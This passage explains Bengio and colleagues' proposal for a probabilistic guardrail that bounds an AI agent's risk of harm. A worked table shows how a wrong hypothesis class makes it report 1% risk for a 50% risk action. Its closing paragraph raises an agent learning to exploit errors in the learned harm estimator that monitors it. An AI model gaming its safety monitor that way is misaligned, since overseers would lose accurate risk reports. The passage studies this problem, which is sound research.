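The proof fails if the true hypothesis is not on the list. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the weight then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. These predict the data as a whole best, but they may be badly wrong about harm.

Suppose a machine runs at normal speed on 99% of days and at high speed on 1%. Its true daily chance of breaking is 1% at normal speed and 50% at high speed. The planner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, both false:

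| | Chance of a break, normal speed | Chance of a break, high speed | Relative entropy per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 1% | 1% | 0.016 |
| Hypothesis B | 10% | 50% | 0.071 |

Hypothesis A fits better because it is right on ordinary days. After 1,000 days, the typical odds in its favour are more than 10²³ to 1. By then, a guardrail with any reasonable α has dropped hypothesis B, the only one that predicted danger at high speed. The guardrail therefore reports a 1% risk for an action whose true risk is 50%. More data of the same kind would further increase the odds in favour of A.

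One reply is to use a much larger class of hypotheses. This makes the class more likely to include the truth, but it lowers the truth's prior probability and so requires a lower α. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, such as a cautious account of how one particular action could go wrong, so that no single hypothesis has to describe the whole world correctly. They list this as an open problem, along with limiting overcaution, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help limit overcaution.

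Nobody can calculate exact weights for a rich class of hypotheses, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate them and to search for the cautious hypothesis. The harm bound would then come from a learned model that, like a reward model, has errors of its own. The researchers ask how to correct for those errors, and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit them.
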